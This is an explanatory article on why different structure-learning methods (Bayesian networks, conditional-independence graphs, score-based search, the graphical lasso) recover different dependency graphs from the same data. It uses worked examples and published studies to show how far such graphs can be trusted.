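# Why Different Structure-Learning Methods Recover Different Dependency Graphs from the Same Data, and How Far Such Graphs Can Be Trusted

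## What does an edge in a dependency graph claim?

A dependency graph is a diagram of a dataset in which each node stands for a variable and each edge stands for a stated kind of dependence between two variables. Structure learning means estimating such a graph from a table with a row for each case and a column for each variable. Biologists use it to look for regulatory links among genes, and psychologists use it to map how symptoms go together. It is also used in cancer care and to find faults in machinery.

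Drton and Maathuis (2016) give an example from biology in *Structure Learning in Graphical Modeling*, a review of the field. They applied a standard method to data on 87 transcription factors (proteins that switch genes on and off) in the bacterium *E. coli*, across 804 samples, and got a graph with 352 edges. Biologists knew of 124 interacting pairs, and 24 of them appeared as edges. A random choice of 352 edges would match at least that many only about 1.5 times in 10,000, so the graph had captured something real. But it missed the other 100 known interactions, and 328 of its edges matched no known interaction.

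Whether those 328 edges are mistakes depends on what an edge means, which varies with the kind of graph. The two main kinds in the field are the Bayesian network, which has arrows, and the conditional-independence graph, which has undirected edges. Both are based on the idea of conditional independence from probability.

### Conditional independence

Two variables X and Y are conditionally independent given Z if, once Z is known, learning X gives no further information about Y. This is usually written X ⊥ Y | Z and means that P(Y | X, Z) = P(Y | Z). Z may be one variable, a set of variables, or empty. If Z is empty, this is ordinary independence, which statisticians call marginal independence.

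*Methods for Recovering Conditional Independence Graphs* (Shrivastava and Chajewska, 2022) gives an example with three variables: study, grades and graduation. Students who study get better grades, and better grades raise the chance of graduating, so study and graduation are correlated. But the dependence between them is indirect, because once a student's grades are known, knowing how much the student studied does not help predict graduation.

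A dependence is "direct" only relative to the columns in the table, so the meaning of every edge in these graphs depends on which variables were included. If the grades column were missing, the same data would show a direct dependence between study and graduation.

### The Bayesian network

A Bayesian network begins with a directed graph without cycles: following the arrows never leads back to the starting point. If an arrow runs from X to Y, X is a parent of Y and Y a child of X, and everything downstream of X is a descendant of X. The network attaches to each variable a probability distribution given its parents. Multiplying these together gives the probability of any complete row of the table:

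P(X₁, …, Xₙ) = P(X₁ | parents of X₁) × … × P(Xₙ | parents of Xₙ)

*A survey of Bayesian Network structure learning* (Kitson, Constantinou and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a toy model of lung cancer. Two causes, one of them smoking, point to cancer, and cancer points to two effects, a cloudy X-ray and breathlessness. The distribution for breathlessness then needs only two numbers, say a probability of 0.9 with cancer and 0.05 without, whether or not the person smokes. The saving grows fast with the number of variables. Drton and Maathuis calculate that a chain of m yes-or-no variables, each depending only on the one before, needs 2m − 1 parameters, while an unrestricted distribution needs 2ᵐ − 1. For twenty variables, that is 39 parameters instead of 1,048,575.

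The saving comes from the missing arrows. A Bayesian network represents each variable as independent of its non-descendants given its parents, which is the Markov condition. An arrow allows a dependence but does not require one. The usual definition excludes unnecessary arrows through a minimality condition, under which removing any arrow would make the graph imply an independence that the distribution lacks. Reading an arrow as "causes" takes further assumptions, which the factorisation above does not need.

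The Markov condition implies independences that are not obvious from the list of parents, and a graphical rule called d-separation identifies all of them. Two variables are independent given certain others if, once those others are known, no path between the two can carry influence. A path may follow arrows in either direction. Most nodes on a path let influence through until their values are known. Cancer lies between smoking and the X-ray, so knowing whether the patient has cancer blocks that path.

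Colliders behave the opposite way. A collider is a variable with two parents that are not joined to each other, such as C in A → C ← B. It keeps the path closed until we know its value or the value of one of its descendants. In the toy model, the two causes of cancer are unrelated in the general population but related among people with cancer, because ruling out one cause makes the other more likely. This is called explaining away. Two variables are d-separated by a set Z if every path between them is closed when we know Z. Under the Markov condition, they are then conditionally independent given Z.

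The Markov blanket of X is the smallest set of variables needed to predict X as well as the whole table allows. In a Bayesian network, according to *Introduction to Graphical Modelling* (2010), it consists of X's parents, its children, and its children's other parents. Those other parents belong to the blanket even without an arrow to or from X, because the blanket includes the children they share with X. Each shared child is a collider, so knowing its value opens a path between X and the child's other parents.

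### The conditional-independence graph

A conditional-independence (CI) graph is undirected, and it has no edge between two variables exactly when they are independent given all the other variables in the table. Drton and Maathuis describe two stronger readings of the graph. In one, each variable is independent of everything else given its neighbours. In the other, two groups of variables are independent given any set of nodes that cuts every path between them. The three readings are equivalent when every combination of values has positive probability, but may differ when some combinations cannot occur.

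For Gaussian data (variables that jointly follow the bell-shaped normal distribution) the test reduces to arithmetic. The partial correlation of X and Y is the correlation left between them after the linear influence of all the others is removed. One way to get it is to regress X on the other variables, regress Y on the same variables, and correlate the two sets of residuals. A quicker way goes through the precision matrix K, the inverse of the covariance matrix:

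partial correlation of i and j = −Kᵢⱼ / √(Kᵢᵢ Kⱼⱼ)

A zero in the precision matrix is thus a zero partial correlation, and for Gaussian data it means a missing edge in the CI graph. *The Gaussian Graphical Model in Cross-sectional and Time-series Data* (Epskamp, Waldorp and colleagues, 2016) gives an example with fatigue, the ability to concentrate, and insomnia. Fatigue correlates at −0.26 with concentration and at 0.31 with insomnia. Concentration and insomnia correlate at −0.08, the product of the other two correlations, so their entry in the precision matrix is zero. Fatigue accounts for all of their correlation, and the CI graph has no edge between them.

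### Two correct graphs that disagree

So far the two kinds of graph seem to be after the same thing. Three variables are enough to separate them.

Let A and B be independent Gaussian variables, each with variance 1, and let C = A + B + noise, where the noise is Gaussian with variance 1 and independent of A and B. These equations determine the distribution exactly, as unlimited data would, so sampling error does not affect what follows.

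The Bayesian network is A → C ← B, with two edges. The precision matrix is:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| **B** | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| **C** | −1 | −1 | 1 |

*High-dimensional learning of linear causal networks via inverse covariance estimation* (Loh and Bühlmann, 2013) gives formulas for such entries. The entry for a pair of variables is the sum of two parts. An arrow between the two variables contributes minus its coefficient, divided by the noise variance of the variable it points to. Each common child contributes the product of the two coefficients leading into it, divided by the child's noise variance. A and B have no arrow between them, so the first part is 0. They have one common child, and both coefficients are 1, so the second part is 1.

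The partial correlation of A and B is therefore −1/√(2 × 2) = −0.5, so the CI graph has a third edge, between A and B, even though they are independent by construction.

That edge is correct because B helps predict A when C is also known. B alone does not help. From C alone, the best guess of A is C/3, with an error variance of 2/3. From B and C together, the best guess is (C − B)/2, and the error variance falls to 1/2, because subtracting B's contribution from C leaves a better measure of A. An edge in the CI graph means that one variable helps predict the other when all the remaining variables are also known.

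A third kind of graph, common in exploratory work, joins two variables whenever their plain correlation is not zero. *A partial orthogonalization method for simulating covariance and concentration graph matrices* (2018) calls it a covariance graph, in which a missing edge means marginal independence. In the example, this graph has two edges, because A and B have zero correlation and each correlates with C at about 0.58. These edges join the same pairs as those in the Bayesian network, but only because C is a collider. If C is instead the middle of a chain or the common source of A and B, the CI graph has two edges and the correlation graph has three. *Relations between networks, regression, partial correlation, and latent variable model* (2020) gives a numerical example in which two variables, each linked only to a third, have a correlation of 1/3 and a partial correlation of 0.

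| How the data arise | Bayesian network, arrowheads dropped | CI graph | Correlation graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| A → C → B | A–C, B–C | A–C, B–C | all three edges |
| A ← C → B | A–C, B–C | A–C, B–C | all three edges |
| A → C ← B | A–C, B–C | all three edges | A–C, B–C |

The three graphs differ in when they omit the edge between two variables. The correlation graph omits it if the variables are independent when nothing else is known, the CI graph if they are independent given all the other variables, and the Bayesian network if they are independent given at least one set of the others, which may be empty or include them all. This last criterion goes back to *Equivalence and Synthesis of Causal Models* (Verma and Pearl, 1990), which proved that two nodes of a directed acyclic graph are adjacent exactly when no set of other nodes d-separates them. Because the Bayesian network's criterion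 is the easiest to meet, its graph tends to be the sparsest of the three.

Epskamp and colleagues point out that two positive effects on a third variable produce a negative partial correlation between the two causes, so an extra edge with an unexpected sign may indicate a common effect. *Positivity in Linear Gaussian Structural Equation Models* (2023) shows more generally that a Gaussian Bayesian network containing a collider of this sort cannot have all its partial correlations non-negative. The sign is a useful hint but not proof, since negative partial correlations can arise in many other ways.

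### Moralisation

Moralisation turns a Bayesian network into an undirected graph, called the moral graph, by joining every pair of parents that share a child and then dropping the arrowheads. For A → C ← B, the moral graph is a triangle. Drton and Maathuis state that if the directed graph captures every conditional independence in the distribution and no others, its moral graph is the CI graph. In that case, the CI graph contains every edge of the skeleton, which is the Bayesian network with its arrowheads dropped. *The Complexity of Morality* (2019) adds a link to prediction, which is that a variable's Markov blanket in the directed graph is the same set as its neighbours in the moral graph.

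Moralisation can add many edges. If a variable has five parents, none of them joined to each other, the Bayesian network has five edges among these variables, and moralisation adds ten more, one for each pair of parents. With unlimited data, a perfect learner of the Bayesian network and a perfect learner of the moralised graph would agree on five edges and differ on ten. An analyst who only counted shared edges would conclude that at least one of the methods had failed.

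Moralisation also loses information. The triangle on A, B and C doesn't show whether A and B have an arrow between them or only share a child. *Data-Driven Learning of Directed Acyclic Graphs in Gaussian Linear Structural Equation Models* (2026) explains what this means for psychology, where undirected networks are popular: no undirected graph encodes the independences of a collider, and an estimated undirected network does not determine the directed structure. However, some patterns of independence can be matched exactly by an undirected graph but not by any directed graph. An example is four variables in a ring, each independent of the one opposite given the other two.

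### Directed graphs that data cannot tell apart

The Bayesian network keeps arrowheads, and it is natural to suppose that the data put them there. Often they did not. Verma and Pearl compare four directed graphs on three variables:

- a → b → c
- a ← b → c
- a ← b ← c
- a → b ← c

The first three graphs imply the same single independence, that a and c are independent given b. They also fit any dataset equally well. The first uses P(a), P(b | a) and P(c | b), and the second uses P(b), P(a | b) and P(c | b). Since P(a) P(b | a) and P(b) P(a | b) both equal the joint probability of a and b, each set can be computed from the other. The third graph converts in the same way. The fourth, the collider, implies instead that a and c are marginally independent and allows them to be dependent given b.

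Directed graphs that imply the same conditional independences form a Markov equivalence class. Verma and Pearl proved that two graphs are equivalent if and only if they have the same skeleton and the same colliders, counting only colliders whose two parents are not joined by an edge. The standard summary of a class is a graph in which an edge has an arrowhead only if it points the same way in every member.

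Kitson and colleagues report that three variables allow 25 directed graphs without cycles. Verma and Pearl's test sorts these into 11 classes. The six graphs with all three edges form a single class, so independence cannot determine the direction of any of their arrows. Of the twelve graphs with two edges, nine fall into classes of three, like the first three graphs in the list above. The other three are the colliders, the only graphs with edges for which independence determines the direction of every arrow.

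No amount of observational data changes this if independence is the only evidence. Stronger assumptions can determine the direction of an edge. For example, Loh and Bühlmann proved that the directed graph is unique in a linear model whose noise terms all have equal variance. But the arrowheads then depend on the assumption about the noise, and any doubt about it applies to them too.

### Faithfulness

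Everything said about moral graphs and equivalence classes relies on inference from the graph to the data. The graph implies certain independences, and the data must show them. Learning a graph goes the other way, inferring missing edges from independences in the data. This requires another assumption, faithfulness, that the data contain no conditional independences beyond those the graph implies.

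Suppose the worked example keeps C = A + B + noise but now has B = A + noise, again with noise variance 1. There is now an arrow from A to B, and the two correlate at about 0.71. By Loh and Bühlmann's formulas, the arrow contributes −1 to their entry in the precision matrix and the common child contributes +1, so the entry is zero. The CI graph therefore omits the edge between A and B, as does a Bayesian network learner that relies on faithfulness, which places C between them.

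*Are Bayesian networks typically faithful?* (Boeken, Forré and Mooij, 2024) gives a more everyday example of cancellation. Someone opens a window, a thermostat responds by turning up the heating, and the extra heat exactly offsets the cold air. Opening the window affects the room temperature by two routes but shows no association with it.

The standard reassurance is that exact cancellation is very rare. Meek (1995), in *Strong completeness and faithfulness in Bayesian networks*, proved that for categorical variables almost all distributions belonging to a given graph are faithful to it, and earlier work had proved the same for linear Gaussian models. Boeken and colleagues extend the result to distributions of any form, including mixtures of categorical and continuous variables. In this general setting, faithful distributions are typical in a topological sense, meaning that any unfaithful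 distribution has faithful ones arbitrarily close to it, and a faithful one stays faithful under small enough changes.

The reassurance has two gaps. First, parameters drawn at random almost never cancel, but a regulated system, such as a room with a thermostat, is built to make them cancel, and bodies and economies are full of regulation. Second, nobody can test faithfulness without knowing the graph, as Boeken and colleagues acknowledge.

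The other gap is near-cancellation. If the coefficient from A to B is 0.9 instead of 1, the partial correlation becomes about −0.04. The distribution is now faithful, but detecting that correlation would take a few thousand rows. *Geometry of the faithfulness assumption in causal inference* (2012) studies these near-violations, and in its simulations the share of parameter values that produce them grows markedly as the skeleton gains cycles. With finite data, this is the more serious problem, because a partial correlation too small to detect leads to the same missing edge as one that is exactly zero.

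### Three reasons for two graphs to differ

Two methods may return different graphs from the same dataset because an edge means something different in each graph. The third edge in the collider example is a difference of this kind. Such differences remain even with unlimited data, and neither method is at fault. They are also the easiest to deal with, because moralising the Bayesian network before comparing it with the CI graph removes them. Any remaining disagreement has another cause.

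The methods may also assume different distributions. Many methods for learning CI graphs use only partial correlations, which determine conditional independence when the data are Gaussian. In *Causal discovery needs explicit epistemic standards*, Kugler, Henckel and Weichwald (2026) show that outside the Gaussian case, zero partial correlation and conditional independence do not imply each other, and give a counterexample in each direction.

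In one of Kugler and colleagues' examples, X₁ takes the values 0, 1 and 2 with equal probability. The average of X₂ jumps when X₁ reaches 2, and the average of X₃ jumps when X₁ reaches 1. X₂ and X₃ are independent for any fixed value of X₁. A straight line fits neither jump, so the residuals from the two lines have a correlation of about −0.13. A method based on partial correlation therefore joins X₂ and X₃, while a method that tests for conditional independence in general does not. Kugler and colleagues consider this edge correct because their equation for X₃ uses the sign of X₂, although this does not affect the observed probabilities.

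In their other example, which shows the opposite case, X₂ is X₁ plus noise, X₃ is 2X₁ − X₂ plus noise, and none of the noise is Gaussian. X₂ and X₃ are uncorrelated but dependent. A method that treats zero correlation as independence will conclude that X₂ and X₃ are separate parents of X₁, when X₁ is the source of both.

Loh and Bühlmann proved that for linear models, the zeros of the precision matrix match the moral graph even when the noise is not Gaussian, barring exact cancellations. The match can fail when relationships are curved or stepped, or when variables are categorical, all of which are common in real data tables.

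The remaining source of differences between graphs is the finite sample and how each method handles it. Epskamp and colleagues note that partial correlations computed from a sample are never exactly zero, so a CI graph taken straight from the data would connect every pair of variables. Each method therefore needs a threshold, a penalty or a significance level, which someone has to choose. *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery* (2026), a survey, lists correct statistical decisions among the assumptions of the methods it covers, alongside faithfulness and the absence of unmeasured common causes.

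Programs that learn Bayesian networks also face a search problem. Kitson and colleagues count 25 possible graphs on three variables, 29,281 on five, and more than a billion on seven. With the number of variables in an ordinary table, a program can examine only a tiny fraction of the possible graphs, and it may settle on a different one when it starts from a different point. An analyst using a single method can observe only this last kind of difference, by rerunning the method on a random half of the rows or with a slightly heavier penalty and checking which edges appear or disappear.

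## How does score-based search choose a Bayesian network?

A score-based program for learning Bayesian networks uses a formula, called the score, to assign a number to a graph based on a table of data. It then uses a search procedure to find a graph with a high score. Changing the score, the search procedure, or the order of the table's columns can change the edges in the result, even though column order carries no information about the variables.

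### Fit and penalty

Two of the most common scores, the Akaike information criterion (AIC) and the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), start from fit, meaning how probable the graph makes the data. For categorical variables this needs only counts. Suppose variable i has rᵢ possible values and its parents have qᵢ possible combinations of values. Let Nᵢⱼ be the number of rows in which the parents have their jth combination, and Nᵢⱼₖ the number of those rows in which variable i has its kth value. The log-likelihood, using natural logarithms, is:

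LL = Σᵢ Σⱼ Σₖ Nᵢⱼₖ log(Nᵢⱼₖ / Nᵢⱼ)

The fraction is the estimated probability of a value given the parents. LL is never above zero, and the closer it is to zero, the better the fit.

Fit alone cannot select a graph, because an extra arrow never lowers LL and the graph with every possible arrow would always win. AIC and BIC therefore subtract a penalty based on the number of free parameters, F = Σᵢ (rᵢ − 1)qᵢ. Each combination of parent values needs rᵢ − 1 probabilities, since the last one follows from the others. Kitson and colleagues write the scores in the form where higher is better, with N for the number of rows:

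AIC = LL − F

BIC = LL − (log N / 2) × F

AIC subtracts one unit of log-likelihood for each parameter, regardless of the number of rows, N. BIC subtracts more than that when there are eight or more rows, with a penalty per parameter of about 3.3 units at 700 rows and 5.8 at 100,000. BIC therefore tends to give sparser graphs. But the fit gained from a real dependence grows in proportion to N, much faster than BIC's penalty, which grows with log N. BIC can therefore leave out a weak dependence when the table is small but include it once there are more rows.

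The third common score, BDeu (Bayesian Dirichlet equivalent uniform), has no explicit penalty. AIC and BIC use the parameter values that fit best, whereas BDeu averages the probability of the data over all possible parameter values. If all graphs are equally probable beforehand, the graph with the highest BDeu is the most probable one given the data. The formula is:

BDeu = Σᵢ Σⱼ [ log Γ(α/qᵢ) − log Γ(Nᵢⱼ + α/qᵢ) + Σₖ ( log Γ(Nᵢⱼₖ + α/(rᵢqᵢ)) − log Γ(α/(rᵢqᵢ)) ) ]

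Here Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions, and α is the equivalent sample size, which the user chooses. *On Sensitivity of the MAP Bayesian Network Structure to the Equivalent Sample Size Parameter* (Silander, Kontkanen and Myllymäki, 2012) explains α as a number of imaginary rows, spread evenly over all possible combinations of values. With α = 1 and many combinations, each combination gets a small fraction of a row. The parts of the formula that contain α but no counts lower the score whenever a new parent multiplies the number of combinations, and a larger α makes this penalty smaller. As the number of data rows grows, BDeu converges to BIC, according to *Dirichlet Bayesian Network Scores and the Maximum Relative Entropy Principle* (Scutari, 2017).

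All three formulas are sums with one term for each variable, because a Bayesian network multiplies together one distribution per variable and the logarithm of a product is a sum. Each term depends only on a variable and its parents, so adding an arrow from X to Y changes only the term for Y. A program can then compare thousands of neighbouring graphs by recalculating one or two terms for each. For continuous data, the usual version replaces the probability tables with a linear regression of each variable on its parents, plus Gaussian noise, and the score still has one term per variable.

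### The same arrow under different scores

Silander and colleagues give the counts used to decide whether to include one arrow in a network for a breast cancer dataset with 699 rows. The arrow would make V3 a parent of V8, which already has one parent, V11. V3 and V8 each have three values, and V11 has two.

| V11 | V3 | V8 = 1 | V8 = 2 | V8 = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| first value | first | 442 | 11 | 0 |
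| first value | second | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| first value | third | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| second value | first | 34 | 29 | 5 |
| second value | second | 22 | 39 | 12 |
| second value | third | 21 | 37 | 42 |

V3 clearly helps to predict V8 in the lower half of the table, where the share of cases with V8 = 3 rises from 5 in 68 to 42 in 100. In the upper half, V3 makes almost no difference, and two of the table rows there together contain only five cases.

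Adding V3 as a parent of V8 raises the log-likelihood from −313.7 to −293.5, a gain of 20.2, but also raises the number of parameters for V8 from 4 to 12. The penalty for the eight extra parameters is 8 under AIC and 26.2 under BIC.

| Score | Change in score from adding V3 → V8 | Add the arrow? |
|---|---|---|
| AIC | +12.2 | yes |
| BIC | −6.0 | no |
| BDeu, α = 1 | −0.09 | no |
| BDeu, α = 1.02 | +0.02 | yes |

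The two BDeu results come from values of α that differ by a fiftieth of an imaginary row. At α = 1 the graph with the arrow is 0.91 times as probable as the graph without it, and at α = 1.02 it is 1.02 times as probable. The data barely distinguish the two graphs, but the output of a program that returns a single graph does not show this.

The highest-scoring graph often changes with α. Silander and colleagues ran an exact search, which always finds that graph, on 20 public datasets, so a poor search cannot explain the differences they found. In the breast cancer data, the best graph had 12, 13 and 14 arrows at α = 1.00, 1.02 and 1.04. When they tried every whole number from 1 to 10, 19 of the 20 datasets gave at least two graphs with different independences, and three gave eight. Even with 32,561 rows of census data, the best graph had 28 arrows at α = 2 and 33 at α = 16. In a yeast dataset,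 they could get any number of arrows from 0 to the maximum of 36 by using extreme values of α. Larger values usually added arrows, but not always.

Scutari attributes much of the problem to combinations of values that never occur in the data. When there are many such zero counts and α is small, BDeu can favour extra arrows, which create more zero counts, which favour still more arrows. Scutari recommends a variant called BDs, which spreads the imaginary rows only over the parent combinations that do occur. However, Kitson and colleagues point out that BDs may give different scores to directed graphs that imply the same independences. They also report that Correia and others (2019) looked for the range of α over which the best graph stays in the same equivalence class. In 11 of 15 real datasets, that range did not include the popular value of 1.

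### Searching the graphs

Score-based methods need a search strategy because there are usually too many graphs to score them all. The number of directed acyclic graphs grows from 29,281 on five variables to about 4.2 × 10¹⁸ on ten. A program that scored a billion graphs a second would take about 130 years to score all the graphs on ten variables.

Hill-climbing is the simplest alternative. It usually starts from a graph with no arrows and calculates how much each possible arrow would raise the score. With eight variables there are 56 possible arrows, counting both directions. The program adds the best one, say X → Y, and recalculates the gains for other arrows into Y, because Y now has a parent. From then on it can also delete or reverse an arrow, as long as no cycle results. At each step it makes the single change that raises the score most, and it stops when no single change raises it.

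The graph at that point is a local maximum. A much better graph may exist two or three changes away, but the first of those changes would lower the score, so hill-climbing never makes it. When no change raises the score, tabu search makes the one that lowers it least. It avoids going straight back by keeping a list of recently visited graphs and excluding them. After a set number of moves without improvement, it stops and returns the best graph it has found. Another remedy is to change some arrows at random and start climbing again.

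Greedy equivalence search moves between Markov equivalence classes instead of individual graphs. In its first phase, it considers every way of adding one arrow to any graph in the current class, and moves to the class containing the best-scoring result. When no addition improves the score, a second phase removes arrows in the same way. Kitson and colleagues note that as the number of rows grows without limit, the search ends at a class that exactly matches the independences in the data, which is surprising for a method that considers only one change at a time. With a table of ordinary size, the search may not reach such a class.

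Exact search guarantees the highest score for the given table without scoring every graph, because the score has a separate term for each variable. With ten variables, each has 512 possible sets of parents, so the program needs only 5,120 terms. It then picks one parent set for each variable so that the arrows form no cycle. One method relies on every acyclic graph having at least one variable without children. The best graph on ten variables must therefore consist of the best graph on some nine of them, plus the best parents for the tenth. The program solves small sets of variables first and builds up to all ten. Another method, used in a program called GOBNILP, expresses the choice of parent sets as linear constraints and passes the problem to general optimisation software.

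Exact programs also discard parent sets that cannot appear in the best graph. Constantinou, Liu and colleagues (2021) explain the simplest rule in *Effective and efficient structure learning with pruning and model averaging strategies*. If B alone scores at least as well as B and C together as parents of A, the program can drop the larger set, because removing an arrow never creates a cycle. The number of possible parent sets per variable still doubles with each added variable, reaching a total of 16 billion across thirty variables. Constantinou and colleagues put the practical limit at tens of variables, and programs often cap the number of parents as well.

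### When the order of the columns decides an arrow

When hill-climbing or tabu search adds its first arrow, both directions get the same score under AIC, BIC or BDeu. Each of these scores is equal for all graphs in an equivalence class, and X → Y and Y → X belong to the same class. If X has two values and Y has three, for example, both graphs need five parameters and fit the data equally well. The program must still choose a direction, and many programs choose it by the order of the columns in the data.

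Kitson and Constantinou (2025), in *Stable Structure Learning with HC-Stable and Tabu-Stable Algorithms*, show how column order affects the graph learned for Asia, an eight-variable textbook model of chest disease. In the true graph, tuberculosis and lung cancer both point to a variable named "either", which records whether the patient has at least one of the two diseases. They ran hill-climbing with BIC on 10,000 simulated rows, with the columns in alphabetical order. The first arrow went from bronchitis to breathlessness, which happens to be correct. Alphabetical order determined the direction of the second arrow, which wrongly went from "either" to lung cancer.

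That mistake led to others. "Either" should be a collider, which leaves the two diseases independent overall but dependent once "either" is known. With the second arrow reversed, the search also got the direction between tuberculosis and "either" wrong, and the graph no longer accounted for this dependence. To account for it, the program added an arrow from lung cancer to tuberculosis that does not exist in the true graph. Kitson and Constantinou explain that if the lung cancer column had come before "either", both directions would have been right and the false arrow would not have appeared. Dropping the arrowheads afterwards would not have removed the error, because the arbitrary choice of direction had changed which variables were joined.

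Kitson and Constantinou (2022) studied how much this matters in general in an earlier paper, *The Impact of Variable Ordering on Bayesian Network Structure Learning*. They took 16 published networks, each with 8 to 109 categorical variables, and simulated datasets of 10 to 10 million rows from them. They then put the columns in three orders. The best order followed the arrows of the true graph, so that every tie was broken in the correct direction. The worst was the reverse of this, and the third was alphabetical.

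They measured accuracy by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of learned edges that are right with the share of true edges found. An edge with the wrong direction counts as both a false edge and a missed one, but a direction that the data could not determine does not count against the program. For hill-climbing on 1,000 to 1,000,000 rows, the average effects were:

| Change | Average change in F1 |
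|---|---|
| Column order, worst to best | +0.412 |
| Column order, alphabetical to best | +0.215 |
| 100 times as many rows | +0.161 |
| BIC replaced by BDeu | +0.028 |
| BIC penalty multiplied by 5 | −0.080 |
| BDeu's α raised from 1 to 5 | −0.004 |

The first figure compares the worst and best orders, which nobody would use by accident because finding either requires the true graph. The second is a fairer guide because alphabetical order is close to random with respect to the arrows. It is still larger than the benefit of a hundredfold increase in data. With fewer than 1,000 rows, however, a hundredfold increase in rows adds 0.360 on average, more than the 0.166 added by going from the worst order to the best.

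The tiny average effect of α is consistent with Silander and colleagues' results, because the two studies measured different things. In Kitson and Constantinou's tests, raising α from 1 to 5 changed the number of edges per variable by 17%, but on average the graphs were no closer to the truth or further from it.

The effect of column order varied a lot between networks. In Hailfinder, a weather forecasting model, the first eight arrows joined eight separate pairs of variables, so all eight directions were arbitrary, and at large sample sizes the best and worst orders differed by more than 0.5 in F1. In Pathfinder, a model for diagnosing lymph-node disease, column order made little difference, because the second arrow attached to the first and the score could determine its direction. Tabu search was less sensitive than hill-climbing, with an average gain of 0.278 from the worst order to the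 best, perhaps because it undoes some early mistakes. For methods that test for independence instead of scoring graphs, the gain was between 0.02 and 0.10.

Kitson and Constantinou's 2025 paper offers a remedy for both searches, in versions called HC-Stable and Tabu-Stable. The program first ranks the variables by how well each one scores without parents, and settles most ties in this ranking by how well each one scores with a single parent. It runs hill-climbing once with this ranking and once with its reverse, and keeps the higher-scoring graph. It then uses the order of the variables in that graph to settle ties in the final search. These steps use a column's position only when two columns are identical.

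To test the remedy, they shuffled the columns, rows and variable names of each dataset 25 times. On 17 categorical networks, the standard deviation of F1 across the shuffles fell from 0.083 with ordinary tabu search to 0.0035 with Tabu-Stable, and average F1 rose from 0.443 to 0.498. On seven continuous networks the variation disappeared, but average F1 fell from 0.562 to 0.528, even though the graphs had better BIC scores. A fast version of greedy equivalence search, which does not need to break ties between equivalent graphs, was almost as stable. It was also the most accurate method on the continuous networks, but it was slow and did not finish on some of the largest datasets.

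Stability of this kind means only that the same rows always give the same graph. A fresh sample might give a different one, and the continuous networks show that a program can return the same mistakes every time.

### What a better search can achieve

When a table is small enough, exact search can be used instead of local searches, which can get stuck. Malone, Järvisalo and Myllymäki (2015), in *Impact of Learning Strategies on the Quality of Bayesian Networks*, compared exact search with tabu search, a method that finds the best tree-shaped network, and a hybrid that uses independence tests to rule out arrows before the search begins. They used 29 datasets with 17 to 60 variables, of which 16 contained real data and 13 were simulated from known networks. Every method that needed a score used BDeu with α = 1. They learned each network on nine tenths of the rows and measured how well it predicted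 the remaining tenth.

On the simulated data, tabu search predicted about as well as exact search, and the tree method came close. On the real data, only exact search did well consistently. On a mushroom dataset, exact search predicted better from about 800 rows than tabu search or the tree method did from about 8,000. Among the exceptions was the real dataset with the most rows, where the tree method predicted best. Malone and colleagues suggest that simulated data are easier because a Bayesian network generated them, whereas real data are unlikely to be faithful to any such network.

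Better prediction did not lead to agreement about edges. On the real data, different methods tended to learn dissimilar graphs from the same rows. Exact search also learned different graphs when the training rows changed, although any two training sets shared eight ninths of their rows. On average, its graphs differed from one another slightly more than those from tabu search limited to two parents per variable. Malone and colleagues think that tabu search tends to start with the same few strong edges each time, while exact search may drop a strong edge if another combination scores better overall.

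Constantinou and colleagues say that the highest-scoring graph is often not the true one, and take this as a reason to average over many good graphs instead of relying on the best one. In Kitson and Constantinou's 2025 results, the true graph for 9 of 17 categorical networks had a lower BIC score, averaged over datasets of 100 to 100,000 rows, than a graph with no edges. The worst case was a model of mildew in wheat with 540,150 parameters. Its true graph averaged −674.7 per row, against −63.6 for the empty graph and −54.5 for the one that Tabu-Stable found. Even an exact search will not choose a true graph that scores below the empty one. The true graph scores that low when the dataset has too few rows for its better fit to outweigh the BIC penalty on its parameters.

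## How are conditional-independence graphs learned?

Most programs that learn CI graphs estimate one number for each pair of variables, rather than comparing whole graphs as score-based search does. The number is usually an entry of the precision matrix or a regression coefficient, and the program joins the pair if the number is not zero. Sample estimates are almost never exactly zero, so the methods differ mainly in their rule for setting small ones to zero.

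### Why a zero means independence

For Gaussian variables with mean zero, the joint density is a formula in the entries of the precision matrix K:

p(x₁, …, xₙ) ∝ exp(−½ Σᵢ Σⱼ Kᵢⱼ xᵢ xⱼ)

If the precision matrix entry for A and B is zero, no term in the sum contains both variables. With the other variables fixed, the density splits into a factor containing only A and a factor containing only B, so A and B are independent given the rest. If the entry is not zero, the A × B term remains and the density does not split. This argument works only for the Gaussian formula. Other densities can contain curved terms or terms in three variables, and the precision matrix has no entries for those.

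A program can look for edges either in the precision matrix K or in regressions of each variable on all the others, because both have the same zeros. *High-dimensional graphs and variable selection with the Lasso* (Meinshausen and Bühlmann, 2006) uses the fact that the best linear prediction of A from all the other variables gives B the coefficient −K_AB / K_AA, which is zero exactly when K_AB is zero. In the collider example C = A + B + noise, the row of K for A is 2, 1, −1, so the coefficients are −1/2 for B and 1/2 for C. This matches the best guess (C − B)/2 from the earlier calculation.

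Inverting the sample covariance matrix gives no exact zeros, and the inverse does not exist if the table has more variables than rows.

### The graphical lasso

The usual remedy is the graphical lasso, for which Friedman, Hastie and Tibshirani (2007), in *Sparse inverse covariance estimation with the lasso*, gave a fast algorithm. It estimates the precision matrix by the matrix Θ that maximises:

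log det Θ − tr(SΘ) − ρ Σ |Θᵢⱼ|

Here S is the sample covariance matrix, det is the determinant, and tr(SΘ) is the sum of the products of matching entries in S and Θ. Apart from constants, the first two terms are the Gaussian log-likelihood. The last term is the penalty, which multiplies the sum of the absolute values of Θ's off-diagonal entries by a number ρ that the user chooses. (Friedman and colleagues also penalise the diagonal, which makes little difference to the graph.) The name "graphical lasso" now often refers to this objective, whichever algorithm solves it, as *Leveraging Low-rank Factorizations of Conditional Correlation Matrices in Graph Learning* (2025) points out.

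The penalty on absolute values can set entries to exactly zero. It grows by ρ per unit however small the entry is, so an entry stays at zero unless moving it improves the fit by more than ρ per unit. A penalty on squared entries is almost flat near zero, so it shrinks entries without removing them. The objective is also concave, with a single peak. Column order and the starting point therefore do not affect the result, although they can in hill-climbing.

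Any Θ implies a covariance for every pair of variables. By Friedman and colleagues' equations, the implied covariance at the solution differs from the sample covariance by exactly ρ if an edge joins the pair and by at most ρ if not. The graphical lasso therefore omits an edge when the rest of the graph already reproduces the pair's sample covariance to within ρ.

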